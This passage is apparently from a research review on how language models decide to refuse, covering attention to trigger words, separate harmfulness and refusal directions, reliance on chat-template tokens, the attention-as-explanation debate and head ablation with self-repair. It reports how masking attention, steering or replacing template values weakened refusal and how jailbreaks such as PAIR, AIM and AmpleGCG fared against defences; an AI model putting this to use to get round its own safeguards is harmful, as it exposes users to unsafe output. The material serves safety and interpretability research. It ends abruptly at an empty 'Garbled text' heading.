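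They then lowered attention to the trigger words in four Llama models, which is the closest thing to a direct test of this span. The models complied with more of the harmless prompts, so some refusals did depend on attention to those words. The paper also tested two other methods, telling the model to ignore the trigger words and rephrasing the prompt. It is less clear about the effect on safety. The abstract describes protections as robust under all three methods, but the introduction says that such methods may weaken them.

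Many of the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones only in their object, so a trigger word such as "strangle" appears both with Christmas lights and with a person. Lowering attention to "strangle" weakens the same cue in both prompts. If the model then answers both, its refusal depended on the word, but the result doesn't show whether it also depended on the combination of word and object.

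Other researchers have changed the text instead. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) cites earlier work in which masking sensitive words in harmful requests lowered refusal more than masking neutral words. The paper's own test covers only five prompts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examined systems trained to resist prompt attacks, including fine-tuned models. Inserting one word common in attacks raised refusal of harmless tasks by 40 to 50%, while matched control words did not. Those models also often refused a harmless task just because it came second in the prompt, so a word's position may matter as well as its meaning.

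*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measured attention to the harmful request while an automated jailbreak refined the text after it. The measure is the attention the request receives with the added text, divided by the attention it receives without it. In Gemma-2 9B, the median across heads fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 as the attack progressed. The added text always had 60 tokens, so its length can't explain the fall. But attention and refusal fell together while the text was changing, so the result doesn't show that one caused the other.

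Hu and colleagues also tested a defence that sharpens attention within the prompt by dividing the scores by a number below one before the softmax. Suppose a harmful word has a weight of 0.6 and another word has 0.4. Dividing the scores by 0.5 squares the weights, and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.69 and 0.31. If the harmful word had started at 0.4, it would have dropped to 0.31, so sharpening can also draw attention away from it. Hu and colleagues argue that either outcome can defeat an attack, so the defence's success can't show that refusal depends on attention to the request.

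Masking can also restore refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that blocking early attention to text planted at the start of a model's reply restored some refusals. A control matched for the amount of attention moved restored very few.

### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal after it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the residual stream at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last template token after it. They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each position and layer, they averaged the vectors for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored a new vector $h$ by which average it was closer to:

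$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

Comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers can't separate the effect of harmfulness from that of refusal, because the model refuses all of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Separating them requires requests that the model handles wrongly, either by answering a harmful one or by refusing a harmless one.

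| Type of request | At the last token of the request, closer to | At the last template token, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | harmful, refused | harmless, answered |
| Harmless but refused | harmless, answered | harmful, refused |

At the last token of the request, the vectors group mainly by harmfulness, while at the last template token they group mainly by whether the model goes on to refuse. In Llama-2, the grouping by refusal appears only in later layers. The researchers also checked two tokens before the end of the request and all the template tokens after it. Across the middle layers, only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harmfulness in all three models.

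These are averages, and individual requests may not follow them. The paper's appendix also suggests that the set of harmful but answered requests differed between the two positions, which could account for part of the contrast.

Steering gives causal evidence. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the last template token. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either one made Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, so this test alone doesn't distinguish their effects.

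To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also a word used to refuse. Adding a direction should change the answer to "Certainly" if it makes the model treat the request as harmful, but leave it at "No" if it only promotes refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer, and adding the refusal direction generally did not.

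The comparison is flawed because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question but the refusal direction to every token, including the template. When they added the refusal direction only to the request in Qwen2, it had almost no effect. In a further test, they took harmful-minus-harmless directions from several positions and added each one in the same place, only before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the end of the request changed the most answers.

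The two signals also respond differently to fine-tuning. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, it began answering new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores at the end of the request barely changed. A detector based on that score in Qwen2 caught 75.0% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. On jailbreaks that insert a request into a ready-made prompt, the detector caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. The signal is useful for detection but not reliable enough to replace a trained classifier.

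### Leaving out the template tokens

If refusal forms at the template tokens, removing those tokens should weaken refusal. Zhao and colleagues gave the models harmful requests with and without the tokens that normally follow the message, and counted refusals by matching phrases.

| Model | Refusal with the tokens | Refusal without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
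| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

All three models refused less often but still refused most of the requests. The template tokens therefore contribute to refusal but are not necessary for it.

Leaving tokens out is a coarser test than reducing attention to them. The template tokens mark the end of the user's turn, and without them a model may continue the request instead of answering it. Phrase matching would count that continuation as compliance. Deletion also removes positions where the model would have done further computation, and it leaves the prompt in a format the model's safety training probably didn't cover. Any of these changes could lower the refusal rate.

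With the template tokens left in place, a researcher could block attention between specific positions. One mask would stop the template tokens from attending to the request, and another would stop the last position from attending to the earlier template tokens. If refusal weakened only under the second mask, the last position would probably be getting something from those tokens other than information about the request. However, no attention mask can remove what the vector at the last template token already contains, and that vector feeds directly into the first word of the answer.

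### Safety anchored in the template

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models rely too heavily on the template tokens when deciding whether to refuse. They studied six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, using harmful and harmless requests of equal token length.

Researchers first added up the attention that each head at the last position gave to the request and to the template tokens. When the request was harmful, more heads shifted strongly towards the template than away from it. For example, one head in layer 17 of Llama-3 8B attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request but to the template word "assistant" in a harmful one. The average shifts were small, and the pattern was different in Llama-2.

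| Change in attention for harmful requests | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the request | +0.005 | +0.153 |
| The request | −0.050 | −0.178 |
| Template tokens after the request | +0.045 | +0.025 |

In Llama-2, almost all the lost attention went to the first token. Heads often place spare attention there, so the shift is weak evidence that this model relies on the template.

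Leong and colleagues then replaced the values that heads copy from either the request or the template tokens with values from a harmless request, while the model processed the last position of a prompt containing a harmful one. They did not directly change the attention weights. They measured compliance with a linear probe on the final layer. Replacing template values in a small number of heads moved the probe's score substantially, while replacing request values had little effect.

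This shows which tokens the last position gets its information from, but not where that information originated, because the template tokens already contained information from the harmful request.

Replacing template values during generation also substantially increased harmful compliance in answers to HarmBench requests. But the replacement values also carry the content of another request, so part of the increase may come from the change of subject.

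The template may matter more for its position than for its wording. When a request to Gemma-2 2B ended in a quotation mark, the mark carried a signal similar to the one at the template tokens, although Leong and colleagues tested only one pair of prompts. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) found that switching between chat formats barely changed how harmful and harmless requests diverged across layers, and concluded that the model's decision depends only on the request. Both findings are consistent with the idea that the model can collect the signal at whatever tokens follow the request. However, the study of chat formats measured internal similarity, and swapping one format for another is a milder change than removing the format.

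### Making refusal depend less on the template

Leong and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't involve training. A probe taken from the template tokens checks the model's internal state as it generates text. When the probe detects harmful content, the software adds the harmfulness direction to trigger a refusal. The table shows rates of compliance with harmful requests under three jailbreak methods, with and without this defence.

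| Jailbreak | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 89.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| AmpleGCG | 62.3% → 5.7% | 29.6% → 3.1% |
| PAIR | 94.3% → 11.9% | 56.6% → 16.2% |

The table covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the defence would interrupt harmless answers. Leong and colleagues call the defence a proof of concept, since the model's weights still contain the shortcut. For future work, they suggest adding adversarial examples to training or suppressing shortcut features.

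*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also works at inference. It inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. A clear signal of harm appears at these tokens and can be used to stop the output.

In later work, *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) trains a reasoning model to behave consistently with and without the template. In the paper's printed examples, this model refuses in both conditions, while a comparison model refuses only with the template. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports results for several defences. With one of them, Llama-2 had a harmful compliance rate of 3.1% when attack and defence used the same chat format, but 46.3% when the formats differed. The paper's own method kept the rate between 2.1% and 2.4% for every attacker format when the defender used one particular format, but the rate rose when the defender used plain formatting.

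### The system prompt

There is less evidence about system prompts. Arditi and colleagues found that the default system prompt restored many refusals in Llama-2 after they erased the refusal direction, but made little difference in Qwen. That experiment added or removed the whole prompt, so it has the same weakness as deleting template tokens.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used PASTA to increase attention to an entire system prompt. Refusals tended to rise with the number of heads steered, while scores on general tests fell. Stronger attention to the instructions may have caused the extra refusals, but the falling scores suggest that the intervention also disrupted the model. Emphasising a neutral passage of the same length would help separate these two effects.

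No published study seems to have measured refusal after lowering attention to a system prompt or to the template tokens alone. For the template tokens, Leong and colleagues changed values instead of attention.

### Where a refusal head has to read

The harmful content enters the model through the request, so at least one head has to attend to the request, though not necessarily to the harmful word. Earlier heads have already gathered information about harmfulness at the request's last token, and a later head could read it from there even if that token is an innocuous word such as "room".

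The head that writes the refusal signal at the last position could read the template tokens instead of the request, as Leong and colleagues' value replacements suggest for most of their models. But Arditi and colleagues found that in Qwen 1.8B, the heads writing most strongly along the refusal direction attend mainly to the request, and Frank's gate head attends to the sensitive word. Models may differ, or both routes may operate in the same model.

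A search limited to heads that attend to harmful words would therefore miss any that read the signal from the template. To find the heads that put the signal there, a search also has to cover positions before the last one.

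## What does an attention pattern show, and what does it leave out?

An attention pattern records exactly how one head, at one position, weights the positions it can draw on. If a word has a weight of 0.5, the vector at that word makes up half of the head's weighted average. The pattern can also rule out some sources of information, since a head that gives the system prompt zero weight gets nothing directly from it.

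When Frank's gate head attends to a politically sensitive word, the attention pattern alone doesn't establish either that the head responds to the word's meaning or that this response affects the answer.

### What the head takes from a position

In the four-token example, the start marker contributes nothing despite getting 0.3 of the attention. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) argues that analyses based on weights alone neglect this, and proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector that the head takes from each position:

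$$\|a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O\|$$

This measure would correctly give the start marker a score of zero if its whole value vector were zero. But a vector's length doesn't depend on its direction. Suppose the value at "make" is 0 along the refusal direction but 20 along another direction that later layers use for grammar. With a weight of 0.1, "make" contributes a vector of length 2, twice the 1.0 that "poison" contributes along the refusal direction. "Make" would look more important than "poison", although it adds nothing to refusal.

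Researchers studying refusal can instead project each weighted vector onto the refusal direction. Yin, Han and Li similarly divided each head's score among the words it attended to. But the result doesn't show whether later components use what the head writes.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights have to sum to one, so it always has to attend to something. Models often put a disproportionate share of their attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. Researchers call this an attention sink. If the value vectors at those tokens are small, a head that attends mostly to them writes very little to the residual stream.

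Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, came across this effect while measuring how attention falls with distance in small base models. The average weight fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off, but at exactly 100 tokens it jumped to about 3.7 times its level at 5 tokens in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 2.6 times in OPT-1.3B. They excluded the 100-token distance from the analysis because their sampling method sometimes placed the very start of the text there.

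The weight on a sink still affects the head's output, because it leaves less weight for the other tokens. If the start marker's weight in the four-token example rose from 0.3 to 0.9 and the other weights shrank in proportion, the head would write about 0.16 instead of 1.1. A large weight on the first token may therefore mean that the head is nearly inactive.

In Leong and colleagues' measurements, the Llama-2 heads that shifted attention to the first token on harmful requests may simply have been writing less.

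### What earlier layers have already moved

A pattern also doesn't show what earlier layers have copied to a position. The amplifier heads in Frank's proposed circuit attend to formatting tokens for both sensitive and harmless questions, so their patterns show little about what information they carry.

This mixing of information between positions was also central to a debate that began in 2019, when researchers commonly used attention weights to explain text classifiers' decisions.

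### The case against attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that process a text word by word, in both directions. The networks produce a vector for each word that can depend on the entire text. A single attention layer then averages the vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction from that average. The tasks included classifying reviews, news articles and hospital records, and answering questions about a passage.

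They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, or how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word while the attention stays fixed. The other was how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Across datasets and classes, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion.

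The correlation between attention and gradients was 0.48 to 0.84 in a simpler comparison network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Attention matched importance better in this network, where each word's vector contained information about only that word.

In a second set of tests, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference, even when one word had received most of the attention. For each text, they also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same.

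Different attention weights can produce the same output when a recurrent network has already mixed information across positions. For example, if the network has copied "this review is negative" to every position, and each position has a value of 2, any weights that sum to one produce an average of 2.

In some cases, changing the attention did change the prediction. This happened when a model identified a patient as diabetic, probably because a few words in the record were decisive. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients and deletion are not a ground truth, that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and that the model might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

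### Does attention at least rank its own inputs?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero and rescaled the others, which is the same as applying a full mask in that layer only. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes.

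Removing the item with the most attention nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item. But the difference was often tiny, even when the top item had 0.4 more attention weight than the random one. In most cases, removing the top item didn't change the model's decision. This could happen because several sentences point to the same class, although the models in this test typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

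Serrano and Smith then removed items in order, from the highest attention weight down, until the decision changed. They compared this with removing items in random order and in order of gradient, which measures how much a small change in each attention weight affects the model's output. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but the gradient order usually needed fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

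They also varied how far information could spread between words before it reached the attention layer. In models that attended directly to words, they had to remove a very large share of the items when a recurrent network had processed the whole text. They had to remove fewer when each word's vector could include only two neighbours on either side, and fewer still when there was no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. This is some of the clearest evidence that mixing is a large part of the problem. It is not the whole problem, because combining attention with gradients often did better than attention alone even without mixing.

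### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed what the altered weights showed. A model's attention layer is trained together with its other layers, so weights chosen by hand for one text may have little to do with how the model works. Finding another possible explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Alternatives are easy to find when a model combines 179 words, the average length of a film review in one dataset, into a single number.

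They first tested whether the models needed learned attention by training versions whose attention was always uniform and comparing their F1 scores with those of the ordinary models. On two sets of news texts, uniform attention hardly changed the scores (from 0.964 to 0.960, and from 0.942 to 0.934), so changing the attention weights on these tasks is not a useful test of whether the weights explain anything. On the diabetes records, uniform attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention did help there.

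Next, they retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. The attention patterns were similar across runs on short film-review excerpts but varied considerably for one class of diabetes records. This variation makes the alternative patterns that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained adversaries, complete models that each had to match an original model's predictions across a whole dataset while attending to different words. This is harder than choosing new attention weights separately for each text, as Jain and Wallace did. The adversaries succeeded, with F1 scores close to those of the original models, but for a given change in predictions, their attention generally couldn't differ from the original as much as Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

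Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this model. The table shows the model's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
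| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter.

That seems right, but the test doesn't show that the adversary's attention misrepresents how it works. The adversary's recurrent layers could have moved the important information to the position of "was", and attending to "was" would then retrieve it. The simple model can't use those weights because its vector for "was" represents only that word. The test therefore measures whether attention lands on informative words, not whether it lands on the positions a given model uses.

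The two sides also wanted different things from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what produced the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but they agree that their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation hesitate.

### What carries over to chat models

The 2019 studies didn't test large transformers, and Serrano and Smith note that multi-head attention and self-attention, both now standard, might behave differently. We therefore can't assume that the effects are the same size in those models. The classifiers passed everything they used from the text through one final attention layer, whereas a chat model has a thousand or more heads, and its residual stream carries information past each of them. So a single head's pattern should reveal even less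 about the output than the attention pattern did in the classifiers.

Mixing is also a problem in chat models, but information in them moves only forwards, so the vector at the third token can draw on only the first three tokens. Attention to an early word is therefore easier to interpret than attention to the template tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also used the uniform-attention test, but in a harsher form. They made attention uniform in a model that had finished training, so the later layers had no chance to adapt, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their models with uniform attention from the start.

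Research on refusal needs faithful explanations. When a head attends to "poison", that attention seems a very plausible reason for the refusal, so it is easy to accept the explanation without testing it. Researchers could test it by masking that word for the head or by changing the value that the head takes from it.

### Adding attention to function words

Researchers can also increase attention and see whether it helps. Dangal and Shakya increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation to test the idea that these function words pass context along a sentence. In four base models with up to about 3 billion parameters, they added a fixed amount to the attention score of every such token, in every layer and head. The largest amount, 2, multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before softmax rescales it. At a distance of five tokens, average attention to function words rose by 16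 to 24%.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive. Their experiment provides limited support for this. They checked only at a distance of five tokens that attention had increased, although many of the null results concern longer distances. The outcome measure is also unclear, because they describe it as a change in behaviour but report it as "degradation", which they formally define as the fall in attention with distance. They don't explain how they measured predictions in this experiment.

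A separate test of recall gave the models four facts about people with invented names and measured how often the right name ranked above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, so the model whose attention fell less also recalled names better. The paper presents this result as the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict, but it isn't evidence against a link. It also doesn't show that attention caused the difference in recall, because the two models differ in many other ways.

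### Averages can hide individual heads

Researchers often average attention over all heads, which can hide a large change in a few of them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases with the most pressure to use the word, average attention to it in the instruction was 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it followed it. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages didn't distinguish success from failure, but a few heads could still have differed. The paper also cautions that attention weights show routing and don't directly indicate what information a model uses.

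*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) also looked at individual heads. The title refers to a psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. For example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment and either include a white bear or not mention one. They did this for 17 concepts and measured attention to the words that named each concept.

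Average attention to those words was about 0.012 when the model had to include the concept and about 0.002 lower when it had to avoid it. But in head 4 of layer 14, attention was 0.068 higher when the model had to avoid the concept. The model has 1,024 heads, so a change of 0.068 in one of them moves the overall average by less than 0.0001.

This head had the largest increase of all the heads, so its effect may look somewhat larger than it would on new prompts. The narrow confidence interval, from 0.061 to 0.076, makes it unlikely that the increase is due to chance. But a head that favours recent nouns could show the same increase, so it is less clear what this head responds to. In the printed examples, the forbidden concept comes at the end of the instruction ("Do not mention white bear"), while the required one comes a few words earlier ("Include white bear in the description").

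Ramnauth and Scassellati also compared this with forbidding an unrelated concept. The same head still attended 0.053 more to the target words when those words named the forbidden concept, but this comparison used only seven pairs. The researchers caution that attention alone doesn't establish causal influence.

A head's attention to a span also doesn't show that refusal depends on that head. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) tested three chat models by removing up to 20 heads chosen for attending to the system prompt, and at most one refusal per model changed.

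### Why a head looks where it does

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not why. Some methods for tracing a model's computation also leave this unexplained. An attribution graph links features, which are directions in the model's activity that researchers have isolated and labelled, and estimates how much each feature contributes to later ones. The method holds every attention pattern fixed at its value for the prompt so that these contributions are simple to add up. Elhage and colleagues froze the patterns in their thought experiment for the same reason.

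*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limitation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The original graph has a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, so it shows, in effect, that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended there instead of to another word, because the analysis treats the attention weights as fixed.

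Their method explains the scores from which the weights are calculated. Suppose the residual stream at the current position $i$ is a sum of parts $f_a$, and the stream at an earlier position $j$ is a sum of parts $g_b$. Most of the parts are features, and the rest is whatever the features don't capture. Leaving out normalisation and position encoding, the score is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_a\sum_b (f_a W_Q)\cdot(g_b W_K)$$

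Each term measures how much one pair of parts raises or lowers the score. In the four-token example, "poison" has a score of 1.6. An analysis might find that 1.3 comes from an "end of request" feature at the end tag matching a "dangerous substance" feature at "poison", and 0.3 from a general tendency to attend to nouns. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the method could separate a response to danger from a response to any noun.

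Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each link between features passes through each head. They combine the attention weight with how strongly the head converts the earlier feature into the later one, so the calculation includes the values, which an attention pattern alone leaves out.

In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the calculation of those heads' attention and nowhere else, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

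Another example shows that where a head attends can carry a lot of information. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph traces the answer back to fairly similar features at "banana", which doesn't explain why the answers differ. The difference is in which heads carry those features. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' attention changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

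Goel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for one effect of refusal. In their multiple-choice experiments, they traced a change in the heads' attention patterns to a feature associated with refusing.

The method explains each score separately, but each weight also depends on the scores at the other positions. If the start marker's score in the four-token example rose from 1.1 to 3, the weight on "poison" would fall from 0.5 to about 0.18, even though the score for "poison" had not changed. Researchers can see the scores for all positions, but they still have to look through them by hand to find which ones mattered.

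The labels also apply only to the prompts studied, and Kamath and colleagues expect many heads to do other things on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating heads, modelled on displays that show how a model's other units respond across its full range of data. Using both approaches on Frank's gate head could show which features draw its attention to a sensitive word, and whether it responds the same way to names and events that aren't sensitive.

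## Why can removing a head mislead about what it does?

Researchers remove a head to test whether refusal depends on it. The test can mislead because a model may still refuse after losing a head that contributed to refusal, or stop refusing after losing one that had nothing to do with it.

### Redundancy

Suppose two heads each write 2 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 1.5. With both heads working, the total is 4. Removing either one leaves 2, so the model still refuses, and each head looks irrelevant when removed on its own. Removing both leaves 0, and the model stops refusing.

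A graded score partly solves this problem. Removing either head lowers the total from 4 to 2, so a score that tracks the total would show the drop even though the answer stays the same.

The fuller remedy is to remove heads in groups. If heads back each other up, that would explain why, in Phi-4-mini, Frank saw most refusals disappear when he intervened on ten heads but almost none when he intervened on one. There are too many groups to test them all, and a step-by-step search such as Zhou and colleagues' Sahara can miss a pair like the one above. Choosing groups by what the heads write may help, since heads that write the same signal may back each other up.

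Removing a group of heads also doesn't show how much each head contributes. In the example, whichever head is removed second seems to cause the whole change. Removing a larger group disturbs the model more, so the effect has to be compared with that of removing random groups of the same size.

### Self-repair

In the example above, the remaining head's output stays the same after the removal. Sometimes, though, the rest of the model changes in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts.

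"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top word. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is removed and later layers are free to respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break whatever relies on it.

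When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, later layers made up for part of the drop in the top word's score. In the examples they print, attention layer 20 contributed more to that score after they removed an earlier attention layer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top word's score, lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that word was gone. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

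The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when old ones were cut off, but the experiment removed layers and didn't measure single heads. The model compensated for the missing layers even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. This ruled out dropout as the explanation, which earlier researchers had suspected because it might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

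Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned to single heads and ordinary text. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, with up to a million tokens of text per model, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where the score is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to this score, and its replacement output adds nothing. The direct effect changes by −1.0. If the score falls by only 0.3, the repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. If it falls by 1.4, the result is −0.4, which means that later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call that breakage.

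They found repair in many heads in the later layers, but it was mostly incomplete and very uneven. The loss of the same head could be largely repaired on one token and hardly at all on another. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. When they compared heads across models, they averaged over only the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

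### How a model makes up for a missing head

Much of what looks like repair comes from later components that stop cancelling the head's output, rather than from components that take over its work. In the worked case, a neuron in a later MLP might respond to the head's 1.0 by writing −0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron writes 0, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives a repair of 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons of this kind often accounted for much of the compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts, so researchers can't find them once and switch them off.

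Another source of repair is the rescaling of the residual stream before the output. A head's output often points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no later heads or MLPs to respond to it, the change in score is

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

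where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal. If the score was 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing a direct effect of 1.0 changes the score by 0.3 − 1.02 = −0.72. The repair is 0.28, and it comes entirely from the division. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of rescaling at around 30%, although they describe this once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the self-repair. They treat it as a rough indication.

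Cancelling and taking over can have the same effect on a model's output when a head is removed. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a small model of each, and the numbers below are adapted from those models.

| | Head writes | Later component writes | Total | Later component after removal | Total after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later component cancels the head | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
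| Later component takes over | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the head leaves the total unchanged in both rows. In the top row, the head had no net effect on the answer before it was removed. In the bottom row, the head supplied the whole total, and a later component replaced its contribution after the removal. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to record what the later components write before and after the removal.

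It is unclear why a model would have substitute heads, since nobody removes its heads in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea, which they regard as speculative, that each layer improves a draft answer held in the residual stream. If the head that usually does a task is missing, the task is still undone when the stream reaches a later head that can do it. In GPT-2 Small, some heads that copy names only as a backup began copying them when the researchers gave these heads the input that the main name-copying heads receive. But the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that perform very basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token.

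Later evidence comes from a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their experiment on the "Aunt Sally" text, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the attention of roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to stop the model repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head starts to, but they haven't yet traced which heads do this. The formula above isn't designed to find this kind of repair, because the repair would be a change in where heads attend.

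### Should the rest of the model be allowed to respond?

Researchers can stop later components from compensating for a removed head by holding them, including the layer-norm scaling, at their original values, or by letting the change reach only one chosen component. They can also avoid setting the head's output to zero, which tends to change the length of the residual stream more than other removal methods do.

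But preventing repair changes what the test measures. With the other components frozen, it measures what the head contributes in the intact model, whereas with them free to respond, it measures what the model would do without the head. A head can matter a great deal by the first test and hardly at all by the second. This may be true of Arditi and Obeso's six heads in Llama-2. Refusal survived their removal, which could mean that other components were already contributing enough to cause refusal, or that they began to contribute more. Measuring those components' contributions with and without the six heads would distinguish the two explanations.

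Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so losing even a large part of the measured effect usually won't hide the most important ones. A search is more likely to misclassify borderline heads. This is only partly reassuring for refusal, because their measure starts from a head's direct effect on the next token. Frank's gate head in Qwen3-8B has a small direct effect and works mainly through later heads, so the measure would detect little. One could replace the direct effect with the total written along the refusal direction, but neither study of self-repair looked at refusal.

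### Garbled text

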